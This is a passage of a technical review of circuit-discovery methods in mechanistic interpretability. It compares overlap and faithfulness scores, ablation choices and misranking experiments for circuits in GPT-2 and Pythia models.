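*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), which introduces CircuitKIT, reports both kinds of score in one table. It compares six methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small, with 256 prompts for discovery and 256 for evaluation. Patching recovery is f when everything outside the circuit takes its values from the corrupted prompt. Ablation faithfulness is f under zero ablation. Overlap compares each method's top 15 nodes with 15 heads from the published circuit.

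| Method | Patching recovery | Ablation faithfulness | Jaccard overlap | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.429 | 0.600 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.429 | 0.600 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 0.071 | 0.133 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 0.200 | 0.333 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

EAP-GP is a version of EAP-IG that chooses its blends of the two prompts adaptively. CD-T splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows the relevant part through the model, without using gradients.

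EAP-GP has the highest recall, at 0.667, but an ablation faithfulness of 0.217. CD-T has a perfect ablation score but finds none of the 15 heads. Seth and colleagues conclude that only the overlap columns distinguish the published circuit from an equally faithful alternative.

The table supports a weaker conclusion, because the overlap columns describe 15 nodes while the faithfulness columns apparently describe much larger circuits. In another experiment, the same sparsity setting keeps 70% of the nodes, which would be about 109 of GPT-2 Small's 156. A random selection of 109 nodes would include 10 or 11 of the 15 heads on average. CD-T's faithful circuit could therefore contain many heads that its top 15 lacks, and EAP-GP's low score could come from an omission much further down its ranking.

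CD-T's recall of zero is also partly due to the reference containing only heads, even though the model depends on its MLPs too. All 12 of the model's MLPs are among CD-T's top 15 nodes, so at most three of those nodes could have matched the reference.

EAP-GP has perfect patching recovery, so its faithfulness is not low in general. The sharpest disagreement among its scores is between the two measures of faithfulness, patching recovery and ablation faithfulness. Across the six methods, recall has a rank correlation of 0.77 with patching recovery and −0.32 with ablation faithfulness, but six methods with one seed are too few to give either number much weight.

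### Two explanations for the disagreement

When overlap and faithfulness scores differ, the overlap score may be misleading because it weights every edge equally. The missing edge in the agreement task counted as one error among hundreds, although the circuit couldn't work without it. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting each edge by its importance, which would require researchers to publish edge scores along with their circuits.

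Alternatively, faithfulness may be at fault because several subgraphs can behave alike. A high f would then show that a circuit can do the task, but not that the model uses it or that it is the only one that can. Hanna and colleagues accept that many circuits may reach a given faithfulness, but they expect a circuit that is also complete, with no important component missing, to be relatively unique.

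In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether circuits are unique, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They ran each subgraph with everything else removed, and 85 subgraphs always gave the right answer. These 85 had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each as a sequence of logic gates.

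The median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These results show that more than one circuit can match a network's outputs perfectly. Choosing the sparsest didn't narrow them to one either. But the counts presumably include circuits that differ only by an idle connection, so the 85 circuits may not be 85 different mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that large language models might not behave like their toy networks.

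### Different circuits in the same language model

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. They trained an edge mask for IOI, then another with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, but both chose the right name on every prompt. If the larger circuit were the reference, the smaller would have a precision of 0.08 and a recall of 0.07.

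The penalty doesn't explain all of this variety. In 20 runs that differed only in their random starting point, the circuits averaged 987 edges and had 20 in common.

The choice of test explains more. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right name was more probable than the wrong one, which is much easier than reproducing the model's full output. When they trained Edge Pruning only to predict the right answer, the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 0.06, compared with 0.34 when they trained it to match the model's whole probability distribution. Fewer circuits pass a stricter test of behaviour, but there is still more than one.

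The few edges that the circuits share may also account for most of their accuracy. The 20 circuits trained with the overlap penalty had 11 edges in common, and those 11 alone reached over 90% accuracy. Removing the 1,158-edge circuit from the model left 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy fell to 46%, which is about chance. If the two circuits were independent, the other one should still have performed the task, unless the rest of the model interfered.

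Chen and colleagues reduced the 11 edges to a chain of three that still reached 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the values of head 10.7 and to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the published circuit's negative heads, which lower the logits of names they attend to. Zero ablation cuts off its queries and keys, so it should attend to every token equally. It would then lower the repeated name's logit twice and the other name's once, which favours the right answer. If this explanation is correct, the three edges solve the task in a way that the intact model doesn't.

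Removing any one of these edges from the otherwise intact model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is odd for a chain, where cutting one edge should already stop the signal. Like the redundant paths, it shows that edges can matter together even when removing each one alone has almost no effect.

Chen and colleagues argue that even this core is unnecessary, because they found accurate circuits without it when they handled the two orders of names separately. Separating the orders weakens this evidence. If the right answer is always the first name in the sentence, or always the second, a circuit can succeed by using position without working out which name is repeated. When the orders were mixed, circuits without the core averaged only 52.3%.

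*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also found circuits whose edges varied around a shared core, without penalising overlap. It ran ACDC repeatedly on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a sequence of words that had appeared earlier in the prompt, and each run used new words of similar frequency. The average overlap between runs fell from 0.80 in the smallest model to 0.39 in the largest. But in every model except the smallest, the edges shared by the circuits for most word frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

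Edges that ACDC selected for only one range of word frequencies were 81% to 97% as helpful on the other ranges, so they were not specialised for words in that range. As a check, the study trained small transformers to use two different mechanisms, and its tests did detect the difference.

Some structural differences between circuits affect faithfulness. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP-IG to find separate circuits for variants of the same task. Both circuits remained faithful on each other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. Low overlap can therefore mean either that the edges are interchangeable or that the mechanisms differ. Running each circuit on the other's prompts helps to tell which.

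Both explanations are partly right. A few edges can be essential while many others are interchangeable. Unweighted overlap counts them all equally, so many harmless differences can lower the score far more than one vital omission. Faithfulness detects vital omissions, but it can't show that the model uses this particular circuit.

### Why MIB can't settle the question

MIB scores many of the same discovery methods with both AUROC and CMD, but it computes AUROC on its known-circuit model and CMD on the four language models. If a method does well on one score and badly on the other, the difference could come from the scores or from the models.

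Computing faithfulness curves for the known-circuit model would remove that ambiguity, and the edge scores already exist. If a method had a high AUROC but a poor curve, it would probably be missing a few essential edges. A low AUROC with a good curve would suggest that the trained model has routes its designers didn't intend, or that the circuit works only because of the ablation.

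## Experiments that test whether a high faithfulness score can be trusted

Researchers use faithfulness to choose between circuits, during a search and when comparing the results. That works only if the circuit with the higher score behaves more like the model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests this on pairs of circuits of the same size, so neither can score higher just by being larger.

### Editing a reference circuit

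The experiments start from reference circuits for 14 tasks. InterpBench built ten of these into its models. Researchers traced the other four by hand: IOI (963 edges), greater-than (235 edges), docstring (24 edges) and a circuit of eight GPT-2 Small heads that predicts acronyms.

The study made rival circuits of equal size by removing some of a reference circuit's edges at random and adding the same number from outside it. It made 30 versions at each of six levels, swapping a single edge or 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of the circuit's edges. Most tasks therefore have 180 edited circuits, which form 16,110 pairs. No discovery algorithm is involved, so any mistake comes from the scoring.

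The study scores each circuit on faithfulness and on agreement with the model. Faithfulness is measured by KL divergence from the model on 100 validation prompts. Agreement is the share of the circuit's answers on 100 new prompts that match the model's, including its mistakes, except on the greater-than task, where the study counts correct years instead. The study computes faithfulness under three kinds of ablation but always computes agreement under resample ablation, with three substitute prompts for each test prompt. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with higher faithfulness has lower agreement.

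| Misranked pairs of edited circuits | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| InterpBench, lowest of ten models | 0.7% | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| InterpBench, highest of ten models | 16.3% | 21.6% | 70.2% |
| All 14 tasks | 3.7% | 8.3% | 33.0% |

Zero ablation misranks more than half of the pairs on greater-than and on two of the InterpBench models, which is worse than guessing. In one of those two models, swapping three-quarters of the edges cuts agreement from 99.9% to 10.8% on average, yet all 30 of the damaged circuits scored higher than the reference under zero ablation.

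Swapping more edges doesn't always cause more misrankings. Under mean ablation, two of 30 IOI circuits were misranked against the reference when one edge was swapped, compared with 25 of 30 when 5% of the edges were swapped and none when 50% were swapped.

Changing the measure doesn't solve the problem either. Under zero ablation, logit difference misranks fewer pairs than KL divergence overall (18.6% against 33.0%), but it misranks 79% on IOI. On the hand-traced tasks, KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all ranked the worse circuit higher in 5,809 of 151,605 comparisons. In 2,378 of those, the worse circuit's agreement was at least five percentage points lower.

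### How much depends on the standard

The mean and zero columns compare faithfulness under mean or zero ablation with agreement under resampling. If a circuit works with resampled signals but fails with zeros, the study counts the low zero-ablation score as the mistake. If it had measured agreement under zero ablation, it could have counted the resampling score as the mistake instead. Much of the 33% therefore shows that different ablations rank circuits differently, as Miller and colleagues' work on ablation choices would suggest.

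There are good reasons to trust resampling more here. Under resample ablation, the InterpBench references agree with their models on 97.3% to 100% of answers, and the IOI reference agrees on 99%. Agreement also generally falls as more of a reference is swapped out. Resampling has an advantage on InterpBench, which trained its circuits against swapped signals rather than zeros, but a score that ranks a mostly random circuit above the built-in one is still hard to defend. The docstring reference is the weakest standard, matching only 34% of the model's answers.

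The resample column is the cleanest test because both grades use the same ablation. Most mistakes in that column are small. On the hand-traced tasks, the median gap in agreement between the circuits in a misranked pair is one percentage point. Each IOI or greater-than circuit gives 300 test answers (100 prompts with three substitutes each), so one point is three answers. An edited circuit wrongly outscored the published one eight times on IOI and three times on greater-than, and the gap was one answer in all eleven cases.

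The study sets no minimum gap, so some of these reversals are probably noise. If two equally good circuits gave different results on ten of the 100 prompts, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of about three points from chance alone, so even a perfect faithfulness score would misrank some pairs.

Checking whether the top answers match also gives less information than comparing whole distributions. Suppose the model gives "John" a probability of 0.52 and "Mary" 0.48. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Only the second circuit matches the model's answer, but its KL divergence is 1.52, compared with 0.002 for the first. Most people would say the first circuit is more like the model, so KL divergence ranks the two circuits correctly here, while answer agreement does not.

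The two measures can differ, but in the study the resulting losses were rarely large under resampling. On the hand-traced tasks, 333 of 50,535 pairs (0.7%) were misranked with a gap of at least five points, compared with 21% under zero ablation. Across all 14 tasks, none of the 81 misrankings under resampling that involved a reference circuit had a gap that large. KL divergence with resample ablation therefore detects serious damage to a circuit fairly reliably, but it is a poor way to distinguish between two good circuits.

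### Choosing among discovered circuits

Random edits may not resemble the choices researchers face. The study therefore ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge-level Subnetwork Probing 30 times each on every task, and cut each result to exactly the size of the reference. It then compared circuits that the same method found for the same task. The table gives the misranking rates for the four hand-traced tasks.

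| Misranked pairs of discovered circuits | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-level Subnetwork Probing | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Under resampling, these rates of 13.2% to 24.4% are well above the 5.7% for edited circuits on the same tasks, but the losses are smaller. The median gap is 0.67 points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs have a gap of at least five points. On InterpBench, only two of 1,310 do. One method's circuits for a task are often almost equally good, so there is little difference to rank them by. For example, EAP-IG's greater-than circuits give a correct year 99.7% of the time on average.

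The difference between the EAP-IG circuit and the published IOI circuit is less likely to be noise, because the EAP-IG circuit had higher faithfulness but lower agreement in 23 of 30 cases under resampling. Perhaps the published circuit picks the model's answer slightly more often but reproduces the rest of the distribution less well, as in the John and Mary example. If so, which circuit is better depends on whether one wants to match the model's answer or its whole distribution.

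These results don't show how often a benchmark would rank discovery methods wrongly, because the study never pairs circuits from different methods. Circuits from different methods can differ much more than circuits from the same method. On one InterpBench model, EAP's circuits agree with the model on 26% of answers and EAP-IG's on 100%.

### Context distortion and the restoration test

The study's explanation is that ablation changes the inputs on which the kept components compute. It calls this context distortion.

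Suppose a neuron in the circuit fires only when its total input exceeds 1.5. The circuit sends it 1 when it should fire and 0 when it shouldn't, and a component outside the circuit always adds 1. In the intact model, the neuron's input is 2 or 1, so it fires correctly. Zero ablation removes the constant, leaving an input of 1 or 0, so the neuron never fires. The circuit then gets a low faithfulness score, and a cruder circuit that doesn't need the constant could score higher. Mean and resample ablation preserve the constant, but they still disturb outside signals that vary from prompt to prompt.

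Results from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* fit this explanation. The study used resample ablation to find its copying circuits in the five Pythia models. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy under resample ablation. Under mean ablation, the circuits' accuracy fell to between 0.14 and 0.68 across the five models, and under zero ablation it was close to zero in the largest models. Each test used the same edges, so only the substitute signals can explain the change.

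To test the explanation, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the discovery experiments. Some pairs consisted of a discovered circuit and a reference. The circuits in each pair differed in agreement by at least 0.5 points, and their faithfulness scores were in the wrong order on both the validation and the test prompts. The study left the circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's signals on some of the ablated edges.

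It grouped these edges by the component that receives them and tried restoring ten random selections of groups at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. A restoration succeeded if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. At least one selection succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 originally misranked under resampling. At the 5% level, 60 pairs had a successful restoration, and the median one affected a single receiving component and 17 edges.

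This shows that the ranking depends on signals from outside the circuits. It is weaker evidence that context distortion caused the original mistakes, because each pair had up to 50 attempts. If each attempt independently had a one-in-ten chance of reversing the ranking, at least one would succeed for more than 99% of pairs. Checking on new prompts rules out a reversal that works only for the prompts used in the search, but the ranking could still be easy to flip.

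The study ran no matched random controls. A useful control would run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how often it makes the ranking wrong. If correct rankings flipped almost as often, the 96 successes would mean little.

Missing edges could also explain some of the reversals, because the search could restore any edge that at least one of the two circuits lacked. The circuit with better agreement might have had a lower faithfulness score because it lacked a useful edge that the other circuit had. Restoring that edge's signal could then reverse the ranking without any context distortion.

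If a component can't work without a particular outside signal, one could count the edge carrying that signal as part of the circuit. The low score would then be correct, because the circuit without that edge is incomplete. The study suggests testing whether the sources of such signals should be part of the circuit.

None of these experiments directly shows whether a circuit is the mechanism the model uses. They use agreement between answers as the standard, and the study acknowledges that a circuit can give the right answers by the wrong mechanism. A more direct test could use the edited InterpBench circuits, where the number of built-in edges each circuit keeps is known, and count how often the circuit that keeps fewer of them scores higher.

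### Keeping selected edges or whole components

The score also depends on how much of the model the test leaves running. The strict option keeps only the edges the discovery method selected. The looser option keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. In GPT-2 Small, if a circuit included one edge from a first-layer head, the looser option would keep all 409 of that head's outgoing edges.

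*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares the two options on its copying task, using the edges that ACDC selected under all five conditions (four ranges of word frequency and a mixture). Depending on the model, accuracy is 0.12 to 0.62 with these shared edges alone, and rises to 0.51 to 0.99 when all the outgoing edges of their components are kept.

The gap is 0.22 in the smallest model and widest in the largest, where accuracy rises from about 0.12 under the strict test to about 0.97 under the looser one. Most of that 0.97 comes from edges outside the shared set, so the score alone would wrongly suggest that the shared edges are nearly the whole mechanism. The complete circuits do much better than the shared edges under the strict test, so the looser test is most misleading for an incomplete circuit.

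The docstring circuit shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Conmy and colleagues tested its eight heads with all 464 of their connections and got a KL divergence of 0.83 and a logit difference of −0.62. The 37-edge reference did worse, with 1.1 and −1.6. Neither version does the task, but the extra connections make the circuit look closer to the model.

Keeping whole components is reasonable when the claim is only about which components matter. When the claim is about edges, it can inflate the score, because connections outside the circuit are kept too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends using the strict test as the main result and treating the whole-component score as an upper bound. The bound isn't guaranteed, since extra edges from a negative component could lower the score.

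### Random circuits of the same size

If a task is easy or an ablation is mild, many subgraphs of a given size may score well. Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size can detect this. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 copying circuits with 100 random sets with the same number of edges. Every discovered circuit beat all 100 of its random sets, which another random set would do only about once in 101 tries.

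But random edges are easy to beat because they rarely form a connected path. In the largest Pythia model, ACDC kept 2.8% of the edges on average. A random set of that size has about a one in 46,000 chance of containing every edge in a given three-edge path. Beating such sets shows that the method found something relevant to the task, but not that it found most of the mechanism.

A harder comparison adds random edges to a subgraph that already partly works. The study used the edges shared by all five conditions as this subgraph. Adding edges that ACDC had selected for only one condition raised accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by one to three points, so the larger gain didn't come simply from having more edges.

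The edited circuits from *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* can serve as another baseline. The published IOI circuit agrees with the model on an average of 94.7% of answers when 5% of its edges are swapped at random, and 87.0% when 10% are swapped. ACDC's IOI circuits also average 94.7%, and those from edge-level Subnetwork Probing average 85.6%. All these circuits have 963 edges. ACDC's circuits therefore do about as well as the published circuit with 48 wrong edges, which is more informative than knowing that they beat random circuits.

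### Networks with no circuit to find

A search that tries many subgraphs may find one that matches the trained network's output by chance, which would inflate its faithfulness score. Conmy and colleagues tested for this with reset networks. They shuffled the learned query, key and value weights across the head dimension in every layer, along with the MLP biases. This destroys the computation the network learned but keeps properties such as the average size of the signals in each layer. They then used each method to search the reset network for a subgraph whose output was close to the trained network's.

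Subnetwork Probing and HISP succeeded under zero ablation, and Subnetwork Probing could also lower the divergence somewhat using activations from corrupted prompts. Conmy and colleagues take these results as a sign that the two methods are somewhat more likely to find circuits that don't exist.

Divergence can fall even if the subgraph doesn't imitate induction. A scrambled network may make confident but meaningless predictions, and removing some of its parts could bring its output closer to the trained network's just by making those predictions less confident. Either way, the improvement can't come from a real induction circuit. Researchers could run the same search on a reset network and plot both curves to show how much of a good curve the search produces when there is no mechanism to find.

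The risk also depends on what the search optimises. When Conmy and colleagues searched with task-specific measures, some small IOI subgraphs reached logit differences above 15, roughly four times the intact model's.

### Statistical tests and worst-case prompts

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned three expectations about circuits into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). A circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should be localised in the circuit, and the circuit should be minimal, with no unnecessary edges. They tested six circuits from earlier research. The circuits built into models met these expectations well, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

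The three tests detect different ways a faithfulness score can be inflated. The preservation test detects a good average that comes from a lucky sample of prompts. The minimality test detects a circuit that scores well only because it includes many edges it doesn't need. The localisation test detects a circuit that can do the task but isn't the only part of the model that can.

A toy transformer from Conmy and colleagues shows how a circuit can pass a localisation test and still be incomplete. Its MLP fires if either of two heads sends a signal, and in the test prompt both do. ACDC removes the first head it tests, because the second is enough to make the MLP fire, and then has to keep the second. The resulting circuit reproduces the output perfectly but omits one of the two heads. Removing the whole circuit doesn't expose the omission, because that also cuts the MLP off from the output, but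 removing only the head that ACDC kept would, because the omitted head still makes the MLP fire.

The copying circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* do well on localisation. Removing the circuit left no correct answers in 69 of 75 cases, and at most one correct answer in 225 in the other six. But removing a large part of a network can break it even if that part has little to do with the task. The result would be more convincing if it were compared with the effect of removing the same number of random edges.

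Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. If a circuit's KL divergence is 0.01 on 99 prompts and 5 on the hundredth, the average is only 0.06. To find such failures, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked at the prompts on which the outputs of the published IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits differed most from the full model's. The IOI and docstring circuits failed on some ordinary prompts from their own tasks.

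Testing more prompts can only worsen a circuit's worst-case score, so a circuit tested on 10,000 prompts will tend to look less reliable than an equally good one tested on 100. Under resample ablation, a bad result can also come from an unlucky substitute prompt. Comparisons are fairer when every circuit is tested on the same prompts and substitutes, and when researchers report a high percentile, such as the 99th, alongside the worst case.
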